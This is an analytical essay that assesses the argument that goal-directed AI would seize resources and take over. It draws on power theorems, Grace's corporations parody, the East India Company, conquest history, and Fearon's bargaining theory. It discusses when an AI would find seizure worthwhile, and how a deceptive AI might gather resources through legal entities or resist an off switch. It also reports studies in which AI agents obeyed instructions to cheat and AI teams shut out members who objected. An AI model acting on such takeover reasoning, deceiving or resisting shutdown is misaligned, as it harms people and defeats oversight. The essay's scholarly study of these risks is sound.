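Free resources can't make an agent worse off by its own standards, because it can leave them unused. Suppose its best available plan is worth 7, and some free steel makes another plan possible. If the new plan is worth 5, the agent keeps the old one and still gets 7. If the new plan is worth 9, it gets 9. If *A* is the set of plans it already had and *B* is the set that the steel makes possible, then

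max(*A* ∪ *B*) ≥ max(*A*).

If getting the steel has drawbacks worth *k* to the agent, the agent gets max(*A* ∪ *B*) − *k* instead. This leaves it worse off whenever the steel improves its best plan by less than *k*. For example, if the steel raises the value of its best plan from 7 to 9 and *k* is 4, the agent ends up with 5. The drawbacks include whatever other people do in response, such as calling the police.

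Few people dispute the usefulness step because it is about resources an agent can get without giving anything up, while the pursuit and advantage steps are about resources it must give something up to get.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a similar gap in the claim that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. To promote a goal is presumably to make it more likely than it would be under some alternative, which the claim leaves unspecified. That alternative can't be the agent doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything else, even sending a polite email. Doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

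Sharadin's solution is always to compare two particular actions. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this isn't alarming because an agent will rarely have only those two options. It would be alarming if acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts promoted almost any goal, but it doesn't. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

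A harmless comparison can sound sinister when the alternative is left out. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but that comparison gives us no reason to avoid him.

A defender could cite Bostrom's paperclip example, in which the agent keeps using resources to become more certain that it has succeeded. Similarly, a gum buyer with a million dollars could hire bodyguards for the walk to the shop. But bodyguards would make success only very slightly more likely, and almost any cost would outweigh that gain.

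Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are a harder case for Sharadin. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. This is a good reply to the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek resources, but it's less reassuring about the goals people actually give AI systems. The bolt factory's AI was told to maximise output, which is an open-ended goal and one that a company might well set.

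Sharadin also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. An extreme amount is usually harder to pursue than a moderate amount, though how much harder depends on the agent. Failure can also be more devastating.

### Power without knowing the goal

Tarsney gives a more general account of when an agent's position predicts its behaviour. He uses decision trees instead of rewards that accumulate over time. At some points in a tree the agent chooses, at others chance determines what happens, and each branch ends in a final outcome. Any strategy gives each outcome a probability, and the full list of probabilities is called a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

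The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by choosing the utilities at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not make a set of goals more or less likely. Every region of possible goals must have some chance of being chosen. The agent must also almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. He calls an agent whose goals are chosen this way a random agent.

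Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions, A and B. Tarsney compares their power in four ways, with different results:

| Kind of power | What A offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that B offers, and others | More likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | Every lottery that B offers, with room to adjust it in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
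| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose A than B |

"Room to adjust it in every direction" means that an agent at A can take any lottery that B offers and move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever its goals, it can therefore always do slightly better at A than at B, so it would accept a small enough risk of something bad to get from B to A.

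Survival is an example of inclusion, because a living agent can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information is another, since the agent can ignore it. Money or energy might provide interiority, but only if more of it helped with every goal, which Tarsney admits is quite an idealisation.

Most real choices are trade-offs, in which each option makes some outcomes available and rules out others, so Tarsney also considers relabelling. Suppose B gives the agent a 1/2 chance of tea, a 1/3 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of water. A lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first has a 1/3 chance of tea and a 1/2 chance of coffee, and the second has a 1/6 chance of tea and a 2/3 chance of coffee, with a 1/6 chance of water in both. Swapping "tea" and "coffee" in B gives A's first lottery, so A offers a relabelled copy of B plus another lottery. But an agent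 that prefers tea will choose B, an agent that prefers coffee will choose A, and the two preferences are equally likely. A's extra lottery therefore doesn't make a random agent more likely to choose A.

Many pairs of positions don't fit any of the four comparisons, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. At A, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. At B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An easily pleased agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it at A but has an 11/12 chance of avoiding it at B. A fussy agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it at A and a 1/4 chance at B. The first agent would choose A and the second would choose B, so we can't predict an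 agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

The problem disappears for an agent that could have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position serves any goal better, so fussy and easily pleased agents would both want it. They would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

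Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable things, such as a quiet life. Even an agent that could gain near-absolute power might not try if its prospects were already very good or the downsides of trying were too great.

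Tarsney does not claim that one agent's power must come at another's expense. If some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all agree to any topping one of them asked for, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents who want different things and won't defer can't all have such power, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means taking it from others. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. The rivalry and no-restraint steps therefore still need separate support.

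### Seizing or trading

How good a chance of success an agent needs depends on what it could get peacefully. Let *W* be the value to the agent of what it could seize, *p* the probability that it succeeds, *c* the cost of trying, and *s* the value of what it could get by trading instead. Assume for now that bargaining has already settled *s*. If a failed attempt gains nothing, seizing is better on average when

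*pW* − *c* > *s*, or equivalently *p* > (*s* + *c*)/*W*.

Suppose *W* is 100 and *c* is 5. An agent that could get 60 by trading should seize only if its chance of success is above 65%. If it could get only 1 by trading, the threshold falls to 6%. The thresholds can differ this much even if the two agents have the same goal and are equally ruthless, because the first would lose far more by giving up trade.

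The inequality also applies to Sharadin's gum buyer. A dollar already buys everything the goal requires, so *s* equals *W*, and seizing the shop isn't worthwhile at any cost above zero, however likely it is to succeed. A high cost can also rule out seizing resources for more ambitious goals. If *s* is 60 and *c* is 50, the required probability is 110%, so the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were certain.

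Grace makes this point about takeover, using the example of wanting a good romance. Taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort or resources, but it would take an extreme amount of both, and there are much better ways to find romance. Grace says the same is true of nearly every human goal. Grace accepts that takeover is probably easier for AI systems than for a person, but asks whether it is so much easier that takeover goes from "laughably unhelpful" to "obviously always the best move".

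The argument doesn't require "always", because a single sufficiently powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if takeover were its best move. But Grace is right that the question is about quantities. We can't derive *p*, *c* or *s* from the fact that resources help with almost any goal.

The bolt factory's AI also stood to lose its future production if a seizure failed. An agent that loses *L* by failing needs

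*p* > (*s* + *c* + *L*)/(*W* + *L*).

With *W* at 100, *c* at 5 and *L* at 900, the agent that could get 60 by trading now needs a 96.5% chance of success before seizing resources is the better choice. The agent that could get only 1 by trading needs a 90.6% chance, up from 6%. Similarly, a tenant farmer may get very little from dealing with a rich landowner and still have no good reason to try to seize the estate, because he would lose too much if he failed.

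An agent close to absolute power would be in a very different position from the farmer's. It would probably succeed in seizing resources and lose little in doing so, and few could punish it if it failed. People might also have much less to offer it in trade than it could take from them. This would be a relevant difference between AI and most of the parallel cases, because libraries, companies and nearly all states live among others strong enough to make seizure too risky. The difference bears directly on the advantage step. It follows from a general account of rational choice that applies equally to a human dictator on the verge of ruling the world, so it isn't an ad hoc defense of the argument about AI.

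But the difference has to be real, and none of the theorems shows that any AI will ever be in such a position. Grace gives a reason to doubt that being somewhat smarter than a person would be enough. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his time, among them. Grace argues that the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems can do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilizations.

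## Does the argument prove too much about corporations?

A large corporation can do far more thinking than von Neumann could, and it pursues goals that few of its employees would choose for themselves. Grace parodies the case for catastrophe from AI by replacing AI systems with corporations and changing almost nothing else.

### Grace's parody

The corporate version has three premises:

1. Corporations are likely to be goal-directed. Pursuing a goal is profitable, and a corporation that pursues its goals inconsistently has a reason to become more consistent.
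2. Their goals are likely to be terrible for humans. Nobody can write down everything people value, and most goals that differ from human ones give a corporation a reason to seek control of everything.
3. Corporations could take control of the future, because they are far more capable than individual people. They might do it suddenly, or they might slowly gather power and resources.

By the parody argument, a world with corporations will probably end very badly. Grace agrees that corporations cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. A few parts of the original argument, such as the remarks about machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but Grace doesn't think they matter. Grace's example of a dangerous goal for an AI, maximising a company's revenue, applies to corporations unchanged.

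Of the five steps, usefulness and pursuit are plainly true of corporations. So is rivalry, since a mine may need the land under a village and a bottling plant may draw on the same river as nearby farms. The doubtful steps are advantage and no restraint, and the argument that Grace copies covers both only briefly. It goes from "more capable than a person" to "able to take control", and from "different goals" to "deadly goals". Corporations are more capable than a person at many things and have different goals, so neither inference is safe.

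Grace expects defenders to reply that corporations are made of humans who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to be dangerous. Grace grants that any of these might be true, but then "the original argument needs to make reference to these things". That demand is fair, but if defenders say corporations are less dangerous because they depend on human staff, the argument covers only AI that doesn't, and defenders have to show that such AI is coming.

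Two years later, in 2024, Grace and two colleagues restated the argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. They put corporations last among seven counterarguments and commented that "we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* repeats the objection and also uses companies as reassurance about a different argument. People avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than they are, and they might manage AI in the same way, by keeping track of which systems are trustworthy and making them compete for users. A reader commenting on its LessWrong copy thought no explanation was necessary, because some corporations obviously could pose an existential risk "if left unchecked". If that's right, the question is what checks corporations, and whether it would also check AI.

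### One likeness, opposite conclusions

Grace sees the similarity between corporations and AI as a reason to doubt the argument about AI, but others have seen it as a reason to fear corporations.

The science fiction writer Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thinks such an AI would lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's plan is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too, because their executives presumably have insight but are not rewarded for using it. He suspects that technologists imagine an AI that stops at nothing because that is how they run their own companies. He worries much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

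In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts that corporations resemble superintelligent AI. Facebook's employees know that friendships away from the screen matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligent AI could easily be in the same position. He denies that the resemblance makes fear of AI absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argues, but that is no reason to think nobody will ever build one. He adds that the theory behind this fear came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley took it up later.

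Most of Chiang's essay is about capitalism and uses AI only to illustrate it, as some of Alexander's readers objected. But Chiang also says that the technologists' fears needn't "reflect a real threat", and his main support for this is a guess about their psychology, which doesn't show whether the threat exists. Insight wouldn't make an AI much safer if the orthogonality thesis is true, because an AI that cared only about strawberries could step back, reconsider its plan and still approve of it.

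The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) had already reached a similar view, with a more careful argument, in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He argues that corporations are artificial agents in the textbook sense, because they take in information, make plans and act on them. A large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, which is why Apple could fire its founder, Steve Jobs. Competition also weeds out corporations that fail to protect their wealth, so the survivors behave as if driven to survive, whereas a robot might have no such drive. Kuipers considers the risk of a robot takeover very small. He thinks the danger from corporations is that they will subjugate humans, who are no more likely to go extinct than the dairy cow. He doesn't consider even subjugation inevitable, partly because the law lets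 companies consider people other than their shareholders.

Corporations need workers and customers, so even a ruthless one would usually have little to gain from getting rid of them. Similarly, a farmer takes a great deal from a cow but has to keep her alive to get milk.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that surviving corporations doesn't show that the world would survive superintelligence. It adds that calling corporations the real danger changes the subject, unless one has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Both dangers could be real at once, since Google, one of the companies Chiang fears, owns the AI laboratory DeepMind.

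None of this answers Grace, who claimed only that the argument as written does not distinguish advanced AI from corporations. A defender needs to identify relevant differences between them, and Arbital lists some.

### Why corporations don't take over

One difference between corporations and advanced AI is speed. Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster. AISafety.info, an educational site, points out that no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. A slow opponent gives everyone else time to respond, which lowers its chance of seizing anything. Speed therefore matters to the advantage step of the argument. This protection is already weaker against AI, which can read and write much faster than people, although an AI that needs a factory still has to wait for it to be built.

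Corporations are also poor at combining the judgement of their members. Boeing can design a better aircraft than any one of its engineers could because the work divides into parts, but strategy mostly doesn't divide this way. Arbital argues that a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a huge crowd of people who voted on their moves.

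A simple model shows why adding employees does so little to improve a corporation's best plan. Suppose each employee proposes one plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On average, the best of ten plans will score about 123, the best of 100 about 138, and the best of 1,000 about 149. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. The model is generous to large corporations because it assumes their managers always recognise the best plan.

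AI developers can also build a better model and run every copy on it, which would raise the whole curve instead of drawing from it more often. But AI systems have trouble working together too. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same business tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. The teams met the business goals better with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, but single agents did much better with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, because that model had trouble with things like sending emails in the right format. Companies have since released much stronger models, which probably coordinate better. Still, the study is only weak evidence about the advantage step, because writing a consulting proposal is very different from outwitting a government.

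The difference from advanced AI that probably restrains corporations most is that they are surrounded by others of comparable power. Even the largest private employers have only about two million staff, or one person in every 4,000 alive. No company has a clear way of becoming stronger than everyone else put together, and one that took up arms would soon face an army. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, suggests that some companies might keep nuclear weapons if governments let them. If so, the good record of corporations is partly due to state control, and is weaker evidence of how a corporation would behave with nobody to restrain it.

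For now, AI systems also have equals: several companies run competing systems, and governments can shut down the data centres they need. This would change if one system got far enough ahead of the others, or if many systems worked together against people. According to Arbital, copies of a single AI would cooperate perfectly, unlike executives, who compete for the same promotions. But this depends on the copies aiming for the same outcome. If each copy sought resources for itself, the copies would compete with one another.

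Personal liability matters because the people who run a corporation don't receive most of what it gains. Suppose a crime would gain the company 100 if it succeeded and cost it 100 in fines if it failed. The company gains on average from the crime if the chance of success is above 50%. But suppose the executive who has to arrange it would get a bonus worth 1 if it succeeded, and would lose 50 by going to prison if it failed. The executive gains on average only if the chance of success is above 98%. Arbital's example is the murder of a rival's chief executive, where the company would get most of the benefit and a few employees would take most of the risk.

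An AI can't go to prison and has no private life to protect, but it may still have something to lose, such as its resources or its continued operation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI agents more to lose by having them acquire property through legal entities called A-corps. The authorities could monitor an A-corp's assets, and courts could confiscate them or dissolve the A-corp if its AI misbehaved. One worry is that a deceptive AI would use its A-corp to build up resources until it no longer needed to behave. The paper responds that such an AI would otherwise gather resources where nobody could see them. That seems reasonable as long as courts can enforce their rulings, but the proposal would not restrain an AI strong enough to ignore them.

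Within firms, the people who own and manage AI remain liable as usual. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) cites the humans behind every corporate decision as a reason not to treat AI as a legal person the way corporations are. A company's choices ultimately trace back to its agents and shareholders, but an autonomous AI's choices might not trace back to anyone.

Each of these differences concerns the advantage step. Arbital's remaining difference, that corporations are made of people, also concerns the no-restraint step. Tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their employees would refuse to be turned into paperclips. A corporation rarely acts against the personal interests of all its directors, employees and shareholders at once.

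### The East India Company

The East India Company had an army, which makes it easier to see how far a corporation's human members restrain it. London merchants founded the Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's land taxes. The Company had previously shipped silver to Bengal to pay for cloth, but it could now use the province's taxes instead.

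Drought caused a famine in 1769 and 1770 that killed at least a million people, and about ten million by the traditional estimate. The Company kept collecting revenue. In 1772 its governor in Bengal, Warren Hastings, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and that net revenue in 1771 was still higher than in 1768.

All five steps were roughly true of the East India Company in Bengal. It could use the revenue and went after it, the peasants needed the same harvest to live on, force paid better than trade, and little inside the Company held it back. Some of the people who made up the Company objected, but many were getting rich, and the shareholders were months away by sea. Most of its soldiers were Indians, and it recruited them without much trouble.

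So human members don't reliably stop a corporation from ruining other people. That leaves the narrower claim that they won't knowingly help it ruin its own members. The directors in London were not at risk of starving. The Company also needed living Bengalis to grow the crops it taxed, just as the farmer needs the cow, which helps to explain why Bengal suffered famine and subjugation instead of extermination. An AI that needed no human labour would lack that reason to keep people alive, and if it had no human members, it would have no human insiders to protect either.

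Most of what eventually restrained the Company came from outside. When it ran short of money in 1772 and asked the government for a loan, Parliament used the opportunity to impose controls, which it tightened in 1784. Personal liability did little, since Parliament impeached Hastings but acquitted him in 1795. The Company had depended on its Bengal army for a century, and when much of that army rebelled in 1857, the Company needed the British state to rescue it. The Crown took over the Company's territories the following year.

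This is a single, extreme case, so it can't show how often corporations in such a position behave this badly, but it weakens the parody. Corporations look harmless in Grace's version partly because today's corporations can't profitably seize a province. One that could do so did, with catastrophic results for the people who lived there.

### Firms without people

Kuipers imagined a corporation with no human workers or shareholders. Few firms are close to that. But when a firm gives a person's job to an AI, it loses someone who might have refused an order, gone on strike or called a journalist. Whether anything replaces that restraint on the firm depends on how the AI behaves.

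*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both the people who give orders and the agents who receive them. Participants earned a few cents for each die roll they reported, with higher rolls paying more. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants left the reporting to a machine and set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The dial let them cheat without telling the machine to lie, and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy.

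In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for AI. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. AI agents obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll task, and about 60% in a task where cheating meant evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. The AI agents also obeyed instructions written for humans, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. For three of the four models, only an outright ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, stopped most of the cheating on the die rolls. All four models are now well out of date (the newest were Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the percentages are weak evidence about the AI that firms use in late 2026.

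Differences in willingness compound when a scheme needs many people. Suppose a scheme needs ten employees, and any of them can stop it by refusing. If they decide independently and each has a 40% chance of going along, all ten will go along about once in 10,000 times (0.4¹⁰). If each has a 95% chance, all ten will go along about 60% of the time.

Real employees aren't independent of one another, since a crooked manager hires people who will go along. Copies of one AI model are probably much less independent. If one of ten copies is willing to do something, the other nine probably are too, and if one refuses, the others may as well. The behaviour of a whole workforce could therefore depend on how one developer trained one model, which could turn out better or much worse than relying on ten people.

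A model that refuses when it works alone may also behave differently in a team. Shen and colleagues based ten of their twelve tasks on real cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted to raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discrimination. The researchers scored the results partly on how well they fitted Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Teams running on Opus 4.1 did markedly worse on this measure than single agents. When some members of a team objected to a project, the others stopped emailing them and finished it. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, often didn't consider the ethics.

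Outright refusals by single agents accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical. But the gap varied by model and task. With the later Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a task about treating hospital patients with sepsis, but stayed the same size in a task about recommending news articles, where false stories attracted more readers. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams.

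In both studies, people set the AI agents' goals, and no agent tried to gain resources for itself. The results therefore don't show that AI has the sort of goals the resource competition argument assumes. They are more relevant to a firm with ruthless human owners, which could use obedient AI to do what human staff would refuse to do. With an obedient AI workforce, such a firm would not face the risk of mutiny that the East India Company faced.

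An AI with goals of its own would be a different problem, because its victims could include the firm's owners. Human staff protect against both dangers, since they can refuse a bad order from the owners and would notice if the firm began to act against everybody in it. Developers can try to build some of this protection into AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the California Law Review, draws attention to what it says about refusing orders. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

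If training reliably produced this behaviour, the no-restraint step would be false of such an AI, and a firm could replace its staff without losing the protection they gave. But a soldier who won't fire on a crowd usually had that scruple before joining the army, whereas an AI's scruples come from its training. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that developers need to test for these scruples in teams of agents as well as in single agents.

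## Do states seize resources when they can, and would AI do the same?

States are an awkward choice for a parody because the conclusion isn't absurd in their case. The five steps imply that a nineteenth-century empire will take land and labour from weaker peoples, with catastrophic results for many of them. Empires did that on most continents, so the prediction was often right.

Critics can still point to states that don't seize resources they could easily take. Monaco has some of the most expensive land in the world and almost no army. Its only neighbour, France, has nuclear weapons but has left it alone for generations. To learn anything about AI from states, we need an account that explains both why some states built empires and why France hasn't taken Monaco.

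One reply to Grace's parody is that it uses the wrong organisations. Suppose people on another Earth, who have never formed groups larger than a family, ask us whether larger groups would be dangerous. It would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations, because the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. On this view, the record of governments belongs in the comparison, but which side it favours remains open. This is a fair correction to Grace, since states help restrain corporations, while a powerful state has only other states to restrain it.

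### The record of conquest

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal reports in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so the average state's risk of disappearing was about half a percent a year, or about 40% over a century at that rate. About a quarter of all states in the period disappeared through violence, though about half of the states that have disappeared this way since 1816 later came back.

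Great powers did most of the conquering. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a book about how they acquired territory between 1816 and 2014, counts 258 cases in which a great power used coercion to take foreign land it meant to keep. Because the count includes only successes, it doesn't show what a critic would most like to know, which is how often a strong state could have seized something and chose not to.

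They also cast doubt on the idea that a state pursues resources as a single agent. In 55 of the book's 251 classifiable cases (22%), people on the spot took the territory without authorisation from the capital. That is how Britain acquired Sind in 1843 and Japan acquired Manchuria in 1932.

Conquest later became much rarer. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, whose figures appear in a book review on the history site Bunk, count one war of conquest every ten months from 1816 to 1928, but one every four years in recent decades. They credit much of the decline to a 1928 treaty that renounced war. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* objects that, in Hathaway and Shapiro's own data, the area conquered per decade was already shrinking after the 1890s.

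States have never stopped seizing small areas of territory. In *Taking Territory*, summarised by Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026), the political scientist Dan Altman uses data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war.

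### Why conquest became rare

Fazal's main explanation is a norm against taking territory by force, which the founders of the United Nations wrote into its charter. Some states have absorbed the norm so deeply that they can't conceive of breaking it, while others obey it because they fear punishment. The difference matters for AI because scruples can hold back even a state that nobody could punish, so they bear on the no-restraint step, whereas fear of punishment bears only on the advantage step.

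Altman's evidence suggests that fear of war restrains states more than the norm against conquest does. If states had come to think that taking territory was wrong, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. But seizures of small, thinly populated areas without a garrison have not declined. In an earlier article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman concludes that the real constraint is on aggression likely to start a war. Someone who thinks the norm matters more could answer that it may be weaker for an empty island than for a capital city.

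Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* examines non-conquest among nineteenth-century empires and challenges the view that the norm against conquest is a product of the post-war order. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling and warns that other powers may be tempted to conquer if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine.

Fazal also mentions nuclear weapons, which made war between great powers far more dangerous, and trade, which lets countries buy what they might once have conquered. Part of the decline could also be because countries whose economies depend on land now make up a smaller share of the world. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science, describes a study of 200 years of data in which such countries were more likely to compete for territory, whether or not they were democracies. When states do seize land today, it is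 often not for its material value. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, trace many seizures since 1945 to military officers who wanted to advance their careers and took territory "to be seen seizing it".

An AI has no officers hoping for promotion, so that cause of conquest might disappear. Land has also become less valuable to conquerors, because much of a modern country's wealth lies in the skills of its people, which an invader can't easily carry off. But an AI that supplied its own skills might be short mainly of energy, minerals and places to build, and then land would matter to it much as it did to a nineteenth-century empire.

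### The conquest of the Inca

The Spanish conquest of the Inca is an example of a small force defeating a huge one. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in what is now northern Peru. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. The Spaniards ambushed his escort in the town square, killed thousands of people and took him prisoner. He offered to fill a room with gold in exchange for his freedom, and his subjects delivered it. The Spaniards executed him anyway. A year after the ambush, the Spaniards held the capital, Cuzco.

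Horses, steel and surprise explain the ambush better than they explain the fall of an empire of perhaps ten million people. Some years before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic, probably of smallpox brought by Europeans, had killed Atahualpa's father and his father's chosen heir. Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed. Many of the peoples under Inca rule also resented it, and some, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, gave the Spaniards soldiers, porters and food. When a later Inca ruler besieged Cuzco in 1536, fewer than 200 Spaniards and a much larger number of Andean allies held the city.

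By one estimate, the native population of Peru fell from about nine million in 1520 to 600,000 a century later, mostly because of disease.

A technological lead doesn't guarantee that seizure will succeed, though people who fear AI sometimes use this conquest to show what a gap in capability can do. Pizarro's weapons were not enough by themselves, and he was lucky to arrive just after an epidemic and a civil war. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, kept most of their land for nearly three centuries against Spaniards with the same horses and steel.

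The Spaniards' local allies are more worrying. The Huanca had good reasons to help the Spaniards against the Inca, and probably didn't realize they were helping to found an empire that would rule them too. An AI seeking resources wouldn't have to defeat a united humanity either, if some people thought they would gain by helping it.

### Why rivals usually make a deal

Even ruthless rivals have a reason not to fight, because fighting destroys some of what they want. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, the two sides bargain over the terms of trade, which the inequality for seizing or trading took as fixed.

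Suppose states A and B are in dispute over resources worth 100. If they fight, A has a probability of 0.7 of winning everything, and the war costs each side 10. On average,

A gets 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and B gets 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

Any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both sides than war. The range is 20 wide because the two sides would together lose 20 by fighting.

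Two sides can stay at peace without caring about each other. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* therefore objects to predicting war from the fact that AI and people have different goals. Economists ordinarily assume that people have different goals, but they don't expect everyone to be at war.

The split can be very unequal, though. Suppose A has a 0.99 probability of winning and would lose only 1 by fighting, while B would still lose 10. A now expects 98 from a war, and B would do better accepting nothing than fighting. They can still make peace, but B will get at most 2.

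Since war is wasteful, Fearon had to explain why it happens. He found two main reasons why rational states might fail to agree. The first is private information. Suppose A still thinks its probability of winning is 0.7, but B thinks it is only 0.4. A won't accept less than 60. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it won't let A have more than 50. In this example, no deal is possible whenever A's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above B's. The states can't settle this just by telling each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. If a state reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength, the weapon may become less useful.

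Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but can't trust each other to keep it. Atahualpa's ransom is an example. Once he had handed over the gold, he had no way left to make Pizarro keep his word.

Commitment problems can also arise because one side is getting stronger. Suppose A and B divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war now would settle both years, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A's probability of winning is 0.7 today but will be only 0.1 next year. If A fights now, it gets 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 on average. If it waits, B can offer it all 100 this year, but A will get at most 20 next year, because B could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war. Waiting therefore gives A at most 120, so it attacks now. B would promise better terms for next year, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. The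 problem is worse when power shifts rapidly, as it might with AI.

### Would AI and humanity go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) thinks that both kinds of failure are unusually likely between people and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. They wouldn't need a government of their own to go to war, since most wars today are civil wars. He sets aside AI that is vastly stronger than people, because it would have no need to bargain with us.

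Goldstein gives many reasons to expect private information to be a problem. Developers find AI capabilities hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a probability of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war, so neither side would have an earlier one to learn from. Nobody knows how well weapons designed against people would work against software.

But these reasons show only that the outcome would be hard to predict, and two sides that were equally unsure might still agree on the odds. Goldstein recognises this and adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and that people may be overconfident. For example, anyone who thinks AI will always be a docile servant will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see nothing to bargain over.

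Fearon's arithmetic suggests a partial reply. If a war would cost each side 30 instead of 10, their estimates of who would win would have to differ by more than 60 percentage points to rule out every deal. A war between people and AI could be extremely destructive for both, so even large disagreements could leave room for a deal. This is less comforting if one side also misjudges the costs.

Commitment may be the harder problem. Goldstein expects AI to keep getting stronger, because developers will train it with more data and computing power and AI will help improve AI. Some of the most obvious things to bargain about would also shift power. Agreeing to an off switch would weaken AI systems in every later negotiation, and agreeing to let AI improve itself would do the same to people.

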